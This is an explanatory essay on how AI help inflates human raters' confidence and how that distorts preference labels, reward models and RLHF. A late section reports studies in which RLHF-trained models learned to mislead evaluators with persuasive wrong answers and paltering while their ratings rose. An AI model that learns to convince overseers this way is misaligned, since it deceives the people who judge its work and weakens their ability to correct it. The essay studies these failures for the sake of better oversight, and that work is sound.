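Study 4 comes closest to a rating interface that shows an AI's verdict beside every item. Participants didn't have to ask for the AI's help, and they still almost stopped answering "I don't know". When money was at stake and a reminder of the payment rule stood beside each question, the share of "I don't know" answers with AI recovered to 8% in Study 3 and 7% in Study 4, compared with 41% and 39% without AI. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but it didn't. In Study 3, for example, money raised the share by nine points without AI and six with it, a difference within chance. Incentives therefore still work on people who have AI advice, but the share they raise starts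 near zero.

An "I don't know" is a useful confidence rating because a developer can set the item aside without interpreting a figure like "70%". If raters with AI help stop giving this answer, the developer instead gets guesses that look like ordinary labels.

Asking for confidence may have a similar effect. Participants without AI wrote "I don't know" least often in Study 2, and the researchers suspected that the confidence question had encouraged them to guess. They dropped the question in Study 3, and the share rose from 17% to 32%. They changed other things between the studies, so this is only a hint, but anyone who adds a confidence question to a rating task should check whether it encourages guessing.

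Press accounts have combined results from different studies. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The "I don't know" figures come from Study 1b, the accuracy figures are averages over the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, and the confidence figures come from Study 2. No single group showed all three changes. In Study 2, the study that measured confidence, "I don't know" answers fell by 16 points, not 41.

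Participants' deference to the AI may have been sensible, even though its advice was nearly always wrong. They didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and if they believed that AI assistants are right about three times in four, 76% confidence was reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because the advice was so often wrong, the deference can't have been sensible delegation. The advice still distorted participants' confidence in the sense that matters to a developer, since confidence rose by 46 points while accuracy fell.

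### Secretly varying the AI's accuracy

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant accurate on some puzzles and faulty on others, so the experiments could show how people use an AI that is sometimes right, unlike experiments where the AI is always wrong. Participants consulted the assistant on more than half of the puzzles.

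In the first experiment, people's accuracy was 25 points higher than without AI when the assistant was accurate and 15 points lower when it was faulty. Using the assistant also raised their confidence, even on puzzles they got wrong. The pattern persisted under time pressure and with pay and feedback on each item. People who trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less followed the assistant more.

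The two figures give a rough idea of how bad an AI has to be before help does harm. If it is right on a share $p$ of the puzzles, the average change in accuracy is

$$25p - 15(1-p),$$

which is zero at $p = 0.375$. On puzzles like these, then, an assistant that is right more than about three eighths of the time should raise accuracy overall. Below that level, people would end up more confident and less accurate than people working alone, which is a reversal between conditions. Above it, they would be more confident and more accurate, and the only question is which rose more. The calculation assumes that people would follow a better or worse assistant to the same degree, and they might not if they noticed its errors.

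The confidence result needs some care too, because Shaw and Nave randomised the assistant's accuracy but let participants decide when to consult it. People who ask for help may differ in confidence from those who don't, or may ask on different puzzles.

### When help makes people more accurate

Confidence can also exceed accuracy when the AI's help is good. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave online participants yes-or-no reasoning questions with known answers. Working alone, participants got 66% right and thought they had got 70% right. In a second experiment, participants answered and stated the probability that they were right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1 and could revise both their answer and the probability. These models were about as accurate as the participants, or slightly more accurate. A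 control group could revise without seeing an AI answer.

Seeing an AI answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. It also raised overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, by 4.2 points, or by 7.6 points when the display included the model's own confidence. Confidence must therefore have risen by roughly 10 to 15 points. Most of the accuracy gain came from people who had been unsure. Those torn between yes and no were right only 54% of the time, so a typical AI answer was better than their guess.

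Overconfidence rose only on answers in which people had started with below-median confidence. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy on these by 8.6 points and overconfidence by 7.0, so confidence rose by about 16 points. When people also saw the AI's confidence, accuracy rose by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1, so confidence rose by 26. Answers that people had been surer of showed no gain in accuracy and no change in overconfidence. The confidence gap between the two groups of answers therefore shrank by about 16 points, or 26 with the AI's confidence shown, while the accuracy gap shrank by only about 9 or 12.

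This looks much like the case of the invented rater whose "60%" labels all became "90%", inflation that recalibration can't fully repair. Sun and colleagues report overconfidence but not resolution, so their figures suggest a weaker link between confidence and accuracy but don't measure it.

Showing people the AI's confidence made them less likely to discount its weaker answers. Answers that the models gave with 80% to 90% confidence didn't improve people's accuracy, but their overconfidence still rose substantially. All five models that Sun and colleagues tested overstated their own accuracy, so their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

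### The ChatGPT users who were no more overconfident than anyone else

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) is often cited for the claim that AI makes people overrate themselves. Participants answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open beside them, and had to prompt it at least once per question. In response to an open question afterwards, 59% described relying on it heavily, for instance by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 correct answers out of 20.

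In Study 1, 246 people using AI averaged 12.98 correct answers and thought they had 16.5. People without AI overestimate themselves too, which is missing from the headline of a press release from the lead researchers' university, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. In a statistical model, the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong among the AI users as among 3,543 people from an older experiment who had worked alone.

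For Study 2 the researchers recruited their own comparison group, and told everyone that accurate self-assessment would earn extra pay.

| Study 2 | People | Correct out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |
| With AI | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |

People with AI help estimated their own scores 3.5 correct answers higher than people without it did, and they actually scored 3.6 higher, so AI help did not inflate their confidence. Both groups were badly overconfident, by about the same amount.

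This comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI, mostly for finishing too quickly, but only 5 of the 250 with it. It is still a better test than the one in Study 1, because both groups had the same incentives and answered the same questions at about the same time. Together with the results of Sun and colleagues, it suggests that inflation from reasonably good AI help is common but not inevitable, and much smaller than one would expect from the film trivia.

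In Study 1, people who reported more technical understanding of AI were more confident and overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlations were small, but they give no reason to think that hiring raters who know how language models work would solve the problem of overestimation.

### Labelling news articles with AI help

The experiment closest to rating work is a news annotation study. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 crowd workers to label short news extracts as left, centre or right. Each worker labelled three extracts, for a total of 372 judgments, and rated their confidence in each label from 1 to 7. They then saw GPT-4o's label and explanation for each extract, and gave a new label and confidence rating.

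The "correct" label for each extract was the political leaning that the website AllSides assigns to its publisher. Wang and colleagues avoid calling this convention the truth, but two trained researchers who labelled the extracts independently matched it 90% and 82% of the time. The crowd workers matched it 47% of the time before help and the AI 49%, compared with the third that random guessing would match.

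After AI help, the workers' average confidence rose modestly, from 5.29 to 5.75, but their accuracy stayed at 47%, a clear case of confidence inflation. They changed only 51 of their labels. Nineteen changes made a label match the reference, 19 made a matching label wrong, and the other 13 replaced one mismatch with another.

The average combines two opposite effects on accuracy. When the AI's label matched the reference, the workers' accuracy rose from 68% to 76%. When it didn't, their accuracy fell from 26% to 18%. Their confidence rose by almost the same amount in both cases, 0.46 points in the first and 0.45 in the second. So on the articles the AI got wrong, workers became more confident and less accurate. A developer can't identify those articles without already knowing the answers.

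Agreement among the workers also rose, from 0.18 to 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who takes agreement as a sign of good labels would conclude that the AI had improved the labels, when it had only pulled the workers towards the same answers.

Workers who saw an explanation with three bullet points changed 20% of their labels, compared with 8% for those who saw one sentence. Length may not fully explain the difference, because the two versions sometimes came with different AI labels. Yet confidence rose by about the same amount in both groups. A rater may become surer without changing a label, simply because an AI has supplied some reasons.

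Wang and colleagues had no group that labelled the articles twice without AI, so some of the rise in confidence may come from labelling them a second time. In Shaw and McClure's classroom experiment, repeated questions alone made students more confident. Sun and colleagues did have a group that repeated the task without AI, so they have stronger evidence that the AI itself inflates confidence, although their task is less like rating.

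### Planning events and making diagnoses

AI help can also make people more confident in themselves, not just in the answer. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and to rate their ability to plan each one, before and after. The researchers took the advice from GPT-4 and deleted one key step from each plan. In their second experiment, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or none, and those who received it ended up more confident in the AI and in themselves.

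People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. A rater who judges a long AI answer faces a similar problem, since the flaw may be an omission. The experiment shows that advice raises confidence, but without a simple accuracy score it can't show how much the rise exceeds any improvement in the plans.

In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) had people make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support. Some support took over part of the remembering, and some took over part of the judging. People without help had confidence closest to their accuracy. Those who handed over only the judging became overconfident, which fits the other experiments, but those who handed over both the remembering and the judging became underconfident.

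Underconfident labels are a problem too, because a scheme that weights labels by confidence will give too little weight to accurate ones. The result also complicates recalibration. Suppose a developer learns that raters who report 90% confidence are right 75% of the time with one tool. The developer can't apply that correction to a tool that does more of the work, where the same raters might be right 95% of the time, and so needs gold items for each kind of help.

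### Do assisted people still know which answers are right?

In Study 1, Fernandes and colleagues measured whether people with AI help can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which the averages so far don't show. Participants consulted ChatGPT on each LSAT question, then rated how sure they were of their answer on a 100-step scale. The researchers then calculated each person's area under the type 2 ROC curve.

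The average was 0.62, where 0.5 would be chance. Confidence averaged 82.5 for correct answers and 77.0 for wrong ones, so the link between confidence and accuracy was weak but positive. Under the weighting rule that Afzali, Jeon and Brbić tested, the average wrong answer here would get a weight of 0.54 and the average correct one 0.65, so weighting by confidence would do little to improve the data, but it wouldn't make the data worse. People with higher average confidence also got slightly more questions right.

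For 36 of the 246 people, the area was 0.5 or lower, which Fernandes and colleagues describe as confidence that is random or worse. Each person had only about 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones to compare, so the estimates are very noisy. If everyone's true value were 0.62, chance alone would put around 40 people at or below 0.5. The result therefore doesn't show that these 36 people tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

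The figure of 0.62 also doesn't show by itself that AI help made people worse at judging their answers. People working alone on the same questions might do no better. (The average of 0.75 from the fraction test described earlier comes from a different task.)

That fraction test comes from *Designing Against Deskilling*, a trial in which 704 people practised fraction arithmetic in August 2026, most of them with an AI assistant available. Everyone then did six test problems without AI and rated their confidence after each one. The groups showed no significant difference in resolution, or how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but this null result isn't necessarily reassuring about AI help.

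But those confidence ratings were about answers people had worked out alone. The trial tests whether practising with AI does lasting damage to people's sense of what they know. It doesn't test judgments made while using AI. It was also a mild test, because in the group with the ordinary assistant, nearly a third never used it and only 39% ever asked it for a complete answer.

### Which reversals the experiments show

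Four of the experiments allow a comparison of accuracy and confidence with and without AI help. Their tasks and scales differ, so only the directions of the changes are comparable across experiments.

| Experiment | How often the AI was right | Accuracy without and with help | Confidence without and with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2, no money | Almost never | 28%, 10% | 29.6, 75.9 (out of 100) |
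| Wang and colleagues | 49% | 47%, 47% | 5.29, 5.75 (out of 7) |
| Sun and colleagues | About 66% or slightly more | Up 5.6 to 7 points | Up roughly 10 to 15 points |
| Fernandes and colleagues, Study 2 | 68% | 49%, 67% | 68%, 86% (own estimate of share correct) |

Confidence is higher with AI help in every row, whatever the AI's quality. Accuracy falls, stays the same or rises depending on how good the AI is compared with the people. Whether help raises confidence while lowering accuracy therefore depends mainly on the AI's error rate. Marcoccia and colleagues clearly demonstrate this reversal, with random assignment and large differences in both confidence and accuracy. Shaw and Nave's results with the faulty assistant also suggest it. The other three rows show no reversal because accuracy didn't fall.

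There is little evidence for a reversal within one condition. Of these experiments, only Study 1 of Fernandes and colleagues measured resolution among assisted judgments, and it found that higher confidence went weakly with higher accuracy. The group averages from the film experiment can't show whether a reversal occurred there. Almost anyone who copied the AI was wrong, and the copiers were probably confident, but some participants answered without consulting the AI, perhaps because they remembered the scene, and they may have been confident and right.

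None of these studies reports that pooling groups reversed the link between confidence and accuracy, but combining the two unpaid film groups could plausibly do so. Most of the confident answers would come from the people with AI, who were right 10% of the time, and most of the hesitant answers from the people without it, who were right 28% of the time. Whether higher confidence would then go with lower accuracy depends on how strongly the two were linked within each group. A reversal is unlikely in the experiments where AI help raised accuracy, because the more confident group was also the more accurate one.

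### Do the results apply to current assistants?

The clearest reversal comes from six questions that Marcoccia and colleagues picked because the AI assistant would get them wrong. They also tried these questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models were often right on five, but all failed the sixth, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Accuracy might well have gone up if one of these models had been the assistant.

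The LSAT results are also dated. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) documents a language model that answered every question on an official test correctly. People who copied GPT-4o's answers and expected to score about 17 out of 20 were overconfident, but they would have been underconfident if the model had made no mistakes. In rating work, too, the assistant is sometimes more accurate than the human rater, as with Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker.

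Current models still give wrong answers when they don't know, some far more often than others. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, uses its AA-Omniscience test to measure how often a model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly. In late 2026, some leading models guessed on most of these questions and others on very few.

The measure leaves out the questions a model gets right. Suppose two assistants each lack the answer to 20 questions in 100, and the first guesses on 60% of those while the second guesses on 5%. The first will give a rater about 12 wrong answers and the second about one, so a rater using the second has fewer wrong answers to copy. The second assistant might also make it easier for the rater to write "I don't know", but the film experiments couldn't test this because their recorded advice always contained an answer.

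The results with deliberately wrong AI are therefore a poor guide to the average effect of a current assistant, but a better guide to what happens on the items it gets wrong. Wang and colleagues found no sign that people's confidence differed between those items and the rest. This could become harder to notice as assistants improve. If raters copy an assistant that is right on 95% of items and report 90% confidence every time, their average confidence is slightly too low, so a check for overconfidence would not show a problem. But they are as confident in the wrong labels as in the correct ones, so the area under the type 2 ROC curve is 0.5.

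## What inflated confidence does to preference labels and reward models

A rater's stated confidence affects training only if the training process uses it, though AI help may still change which answer the rater picks. A figure such as "90% sure" could set a soft label, a margin or a weight, determine which labels to discard, or make a rater's vote count for more when several raters vote. Developers and researchers already use all five methods, though mostly with other numbers, such as how much better one answer is or how many raters agree. Predicting the effect of inflated confidence therefore partly means working out how it would change the results of these methods.

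### How confidence can enter training

With $\sigma$ as shorthand, the Bradley-Terry formula for answers $a$ and $b$ with scores $r_a$ and $r_b$ becomes:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\sigma(r_a-r_b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Ordinary training treats every label as certain. If the rater picked $a$, the penalty is $-\log\sigma(r_a-r_b)$, which keeps falling as the gap widens. A soft label $p$ is the probability that $a$ is better, and the penalty then covers both possibilities:

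$$L=-p\log\sigma(r_a-r_b)-(1-p)\log\sigma(r_b-r_a)$$

A rater's "90% sure" could serve directly as $p=0.9$, but the documented soft labels are based on preference strength or agreement among annotators. Apple researchers in 2024 derived $p$ from the strength of a preference, according to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which gives example values from 0.95 for the strongest down to 0.65 for the weakest. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports training a later reward model in a similar way. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead sets $p$ to the share of annotators who prefer an answer, so four votes out of five give 0.8.

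Margins in the training penalty require a wider score gap for stronger preferences. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 team used the penalty $-\log\sigma(r_a-r_b-m)$ and tried margins $m$ of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for answers that raters called significantly better, better, slightly better and negligibly better. With a margin of 3, the score gap must reach 3, equivalent to a 95% preference, before the penalty falls to what it would be for equal scores with no margin. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses margins of 1 to 3 in a related method that trains the main model on the labels without a separate reward model.

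Example weights multiply the whole penalty for a label. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) counts strong preferences up to three times as much as slight ones, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to a later Nvidia dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries steeper weights of 1, 3 and 10, depending on how far apart the two answers' quality grades are. Afzali and colleagues did test a weighting scheme that used confidence, but the confidence was an AI annotator's.

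A developer can also throw away doubtful labels. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on scoring generated images, had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair of images and trained only on pairs with "inter-annotator confidence" above 95%. Despite its name, this measures agreement between annotators.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, discarded labels based on the raters' stated confidence. They used MultiPref, a public dataset whose raters marked each judgment "absolutely-confident", "fairly-confident", "not-confident" or "random-guess". Removing the last two groups had small and mixed effects on the trained model. On one benchmark, its win rate fell from 39.5% to 38.7%, but rose from 35.6% to 36.1% after a correction for answer length. On the other, it rose from 43.7% to 45.2%.

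This was a weak test of confidence filtering, because the filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 annotations. Raters had marked 69% of their judgments "absolutely-confident" and another 27% "fairly-confident". Whatever the reason, ratings this concentrated at the top of the scale can't do much to distinguish one judgment from another.

The documented methods for combining votes weight each rater by track record. Huang and colleagues' main method estimates each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement across the whole dataset and gives reliable raters more weight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to annotators who contradict themselves. Either method would need only a small change to weight votes by how sure each rater feels.

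### Strength is a poor substitute for confidence

Most of these methods use strength of preference, which is different from confidence. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as having a field for the strength of each preference, separate from confidence. Afsharrad and colleagues mention confidence scores as another kind of feedback that needs a principled method, but their own method models strength.

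The strength of a preference carries some information about whether annotators will agree on it. Khorasani and colleagues checked this on the HelpSteer3 data by setting aside one annotator's vote and comparing it with the others. The held-out vote favored the same response 96.4% of the time when the preference was weak, and 100% of the time when it was moderate or strong. The check covers only cases where the remaining annotators all agreed on a direction, so the percentages are higher than they would be for the whole dataset. The researchers also warn that the check doesn't establish calibration, since a vote that other people repeat may still be wrong.

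Strength ratings can also differ between groups of annotators for reasons unrelated to the answers. The HelpSteer3 annotators came from two vendors, and one vendor's annotators gave more strong judgments while the other's more often said "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the first vendor trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to be more decisive, but add that the second vendor's questions may have been easier. If training was the cause, a loss weighted by strength gave the first vendor's annotators extra influence because of their rating style. AI help could inflate confidence ratings in the same way.

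### The score gap that a label asks for

A soft label asks for a particular gap between the two scores. Write the gap as $\Delta=r_a-r_b$. The slope of the soft-label penalty is

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta}=\sigma(\Delta)-p,$$

which is zero when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, and so when

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The reward gap that best fits a label is the label's log-odds. A label of 0.9 gives a gap of $\log 9\approx 2.20$, while a label of 0.6 gives $\log 1.5\approx 0.41$. If a rater says 90% when 60% is right, the gap is therefore more than five times too wide. The problem grows quickly near the top of the scale, where a label of 0.99 gives a gap of 4.60.

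A reward model rarely reproduces the reward gap implied by any single label, since the same parameters have to fit thousands of pairs. This can protect it from overconfident labels. Suppose that in many pairs one answer cites its sources and the other doesn't, and the sourced answer is always better. Raters pick it 60% of the time and say they are 90% sure every time. The sourced answer then gets a soft label of 0.9 in 60% of the pairs and 0.1 in the rest. The average is 0.58, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.32. The raters' confident mistakes cancel most of their confident successes, and the model still scores the better answer higher.

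Inflated confidence is most dangerous when raters' errors follow a pattern that the reward model can learn. If the raters all make the same mistake, their errors don't cancel out. For example, if they share an assistant that favours long answers, and they pick the longer answer every time with 90% confidence, the model learns a reward gap of 2.20 in favour of length.

### When confident labels make the data worse

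Discarding or weighting labels by confidence can also make a dataset less accurate. This happens in the invented set of 2,000 labels because most of the confident labels come from the raters with AI help, who are less accurate.

| What the developer does | Accuracy, after weighting | Influence of assisted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every label equally | 63.0% | 50% |
| Counts confident labels three times | 61.1% | 68% |
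| Keeps only confident labels | 58.9% | 89% |

The middle row comes from the 530 correct labels out of 900 confident ones and the 730 correct out of 1,100 unsure ones:

$$\frac{3\times 530+730}{3\times 900+1100}=\frac{2320}{3800}\approx 61.1\%$$

The fall happens because weighting or selecting labels by confidence alone shifts the dataset towards the raters who used the assistant, as the right-hand column shows. If the reward model can't distinguish these pairs, the gap by which it favours the better answer shrinks from 0.53 with equal counting to 0.45 with triple weights and 0.36 with confident labels only. The model still favours the better answer, but the developer paid for 2,000 labels and made the dataset worse by trying to clean it. This is the pooled kind of reversal, which can happen even if no individual rater is less accurate when more confident.

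*HelpSteer2-Preference* gives a sensible reason for weighting preferences by strength. Annotation errors are more common among slight preferences, so giving strong ones more weight makes training less sensitive to errors. The same argument would support weighting by confidence where errors are concentrated among unsure labels, but in the pooled data above they are concentrated among confident ones.

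Votes can go wrong with just three people. Suppose three raters judge independently, and the two answers are equally likely to be the better one beforehand. One rater picks $a$ and is 90% sure. The other two pick $b$, and each is right 70% of the time. Adding the three raters' log-odds, which amounts to multiplying their odds as before, gives odds in favour of $a$ of

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^2\approx 1.65,$$

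or a probability of 62%. The confident rater outvotes the other two, and rightly so if the 90% is sound. If that rater is really right only 55% of the time, the first factor falls from 9 to 1.22, and the probability that $a$ is better is just 18%. The vote has picked the answer that is probably worse. A simple majority, which ignores confidence altogether, would have picked the better one.

The confident rater would need a real accuracy of about 84.5% to deserve to outvote the other two. If AI help had pushed all three raters to say 90%, the pair would have won, correctly, and the only error would have been an overconfident result, with $a$ at 10% instead of 18%. The wrong answer wins when the inflation is uneven, either because some raters use an assistant and others don't, or because the same assistant makes some people much surer than others.

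### Why more raters may not help

Developers usually deal with unreliable raters by hiring more of them. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. But if all five copy the same assistant, which is itself right 70% of the time, their majority is also right 70% of the time, so the four extra labels add cost without improving accuracy.

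Copied judgments also make a label look far more reliable than it is. A developer who assumes that five agreeing raters erred independently, and so multiplies their odds, gets 98.6% confidence in a label that deserves 70%. Used as a soft label, that 98.6% would train the reward model toward a reward gap of 4.24 between the two responses, when the right gap is 0.85. A sixth copy would raise the confidence further.

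Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a general version of this result. When judgments share a lasting bias, a method that treats them as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. In their example, a rater prefers the longer of two answers, and the platform asks two reviewers in turn whether the label is sound. If both reviewers also prefer long answers, both approve, and the platform accepts the label because three people appear to have reached it independently.

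Their remedy is to consider two explanations after each approval: the label may be right, or it may be wrong and approved because of a shared bias. When the next reviewer's expected verdict is the same under both explanations, that verdict can't distinguish them, and the platform should do something else, such as getting a fresh label or sending the item to an arbitrator. In experiments where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, tracking the two possibilities jointly cut the expected loss from errors and costs by an average of 4.65%, compared with tracking them separately. This gain is modest, even though the system already knew how strong the biases were. A fresh label would probably not help much if it came from another person with the same assistant.

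*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how strongly people converge when they see the same suggestions. In the main part of an experiment with 410 annotators, five people assigned themes, such as employers or mistrust, to each of 200 quotes from community conversations about Covid-19. Some annotators saw themes suggested by GPT-4, and a control group saw no suggestions. A theme counted if at least three of the five people chose it.

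The majority of annotators chose about 40% of the tags GPT-4 would have suggested when they saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4's tags rose from 8% to as much as 38% when the interface highlighted them in advance. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotes to 19. Annotators who had seen suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers, though they reported it only once, at the end of the task.

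The tagging task is subjective, so the experiment can't show that the labels became less accurate. GPT-4 may have identified themes that people had missed. The experiment does show that a majority vote among five raters offers little protection when something influences all of them. A filter like the one in *HPSv3*, which keeps only items with near-total agreement, would pass more labels after AI help for reasons unrelated to their quality. In the news-labelling experiment by Wang and colleagues, agreement rose in this way while accuracy stayed at 47%.

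Shared suggestions also distort tests of the AI. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's tags against the majority labels on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.47 against labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who saw GPT-4's suggestions. If a developer builds gold items with help from the assistant under test, both the assistant and the raters who agree with it will look better than they are.

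The HelpSteer3 project avoided the problem by letting annotators search the internet but forbidding them to use language models. That rule doesn't suit scalable oversight, which deals with tasks that people can't judge without AI help.

### Where the hard items go

Some of the most useful ratings are those in which the rater declines to choose between answers. Apple's 2025 report found that graders disagreed on about 20% to 30% of its preference data, usually because the question was subjective, difficult or obscure. Graders also struggled to agree on a preference when they had trouble judging how helpful the answers were. A developer can give such items to experts or leave them out, but only if the data marks them as hard.

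Current datasets mark comparisons that raters were unsure about rather poorly. On the scale that Afsharrad and colleagues analyse, the middle option covers both "these answers are about equally good" and "I can't tell which is better", although a rater may be quite certain of a tie. HelpSteer3 gave its annotators no middle option, so they had to say that one answer was at least slightly better or that neither was valid. When some slightly preferred one answer and some the other, and the average rounded to zero, the team left the pair out of reward-model training.

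Raters with an assistant could mark even fewer hard items, since participants in the film-trivia experiments almost stopped answering "I don't know" when they had AI help. Suppose raters working alone would decline to judge 350 of 1,000 pairs and get 80% of the other 650 right. With an assistant, they decline only 10. If they do no better than chance on the 340 extra pairs and still get 80% of the original 650 right, the dataset grows from 650 labels to 990, but its accuracy falls from 80% to about 70%. Seeing the same suggestions may also lead raters to agree on the 340 extra labels, and a check for disagreement would then miss them.

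Errors on hard items may be especially harmful to a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public preference dataset after swapping some of the labels. Swapping labels on the easiest 30% of pairs, those with the widest score gaps, left most of the reward signal intact. Swapping them on the hardest 30%, those with the narrowest gaps, nearly destroyed it. The smaller model's preference reversed on 40% of pairs after the hard swaps, compared with 23% after the easy ones.

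This experiment exaggerates what would happen if raters stopped answering "can't tell", because Wu made every label on the hard pairs wrong, while people who guess are wrong only about half the time. An assistant that consistently misled raters could bring their error rate closer to the one Wu used.

Pairwise accuracy, the usual quality check, may not reveal the damage. It measures how often the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. When Wu swapped 10% of labels at random, pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. But swapping about 16% halved the average score gap in the smaller of the two models tested, and swapping about 33% halved it in the larger. As the labels got noisier, the scores also tracked answer length more closely.

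Asking raters to explain their choices does not reliably identify doubtful labels, because people can give a good explanation for a guess. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of AI answers and then justified each choice. In a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many went on to praise the answer they had rejected.

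### Models that learn to be convincing

The harm could spread beyond the reward model, because developers use its scores to train the main model, whose answers then go back to raters. Suppose an assistant makes raters surer of answers that look good, and a training scheme gives those confident labels extra influence. The reward model would learn to give high scores to the features that made the answers look good, and the main model would learn to produce them. Raters would find its new answers harder to fault and become surer still. If the assistant is a version of the main model, it may also favor the same features.

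An invented example shows how much the first steps depend on *where* raters feel sure. Suppose 100 pairs each set a plain correct answer against a polished wrong one. Raters pick the correct answer 55 times and the wrong one 45 times, so ordinary training would teach the reward model to prefer correct answers, if only slightly. If the raters say "90% sure" every time, the average soft label for the polished answer is

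$$0.45\times 0.9+0.55\times 0.1=0.46,$$

and the correct answers still win. But suppose polish makes raters 90% sure when they pick the wrong answer, while those who pick the plain correct one are only 60% sure. The average becomes

$$0.45\times 0.9+0.55\times 0.4=0.625,$$

and the reward model now prefers the wrong answers, although most of the labels were right.

The second case requires raters within one condition to be more confident in their mistaken labels than in their correct ones. Experiments on people with AI help have not shown this reversal. The LSAT participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study were still slightly more confident in their correct answers. But that result is an average over all kinds of questions, and a reversal only on polished falsehoods would be enough to start the loop. A developer could check for one by including gold items that pair a plain correct answer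 with a polished wrong one.

The later steps of the loop have better support. In the early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems were correct. After training on preference labels, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model's answers were more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Nobody had told the model to mislead people, but training rewarded answers that people approved of, including persuasive wrong ones.

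*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a wider range of misleading language. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On the same benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). A developer who watched only the ratings would have seen an improvement.

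The reward model's own scores are just as uninformative. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had reward models pick the highest-scoring ones. One reward model was trained on data with half the labels swapped at random, which left it nothing to learn. As expected, its picks were no better than random ones, according to a model trained on the original labels. But its top score still rose as it had more answers to choose from, because the best of 64 scores is at least as high as the best of any smaller number drawn from them. A developer therefore can't take a rising reward score as evidence that the answers are getting better.

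When judgments are used as training rewards, approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

These experiments show that models can learn to convince raters even when nobody uses the raters' confidence figures, so ignoring confidence would not prevent the problem. Weighting labels by confidence without checking whether it is warranted might speed up this learning, if raters feel surest about the most persuasive answers, but none of the experiments tested this.

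### When confidence is still worth using

A developer who discards all confidence ratings because of these distortions loses useful information, since raters often know which of their judgments are shaky. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three annotators judged each of 150 pairs and marked every judgment as a guess, a leaning or certain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. Agreement isn't accuracy, but confidence that predicts agreement is probably related to accuracy too, unless something like a shared assistant produced both the confidence and the agreement.

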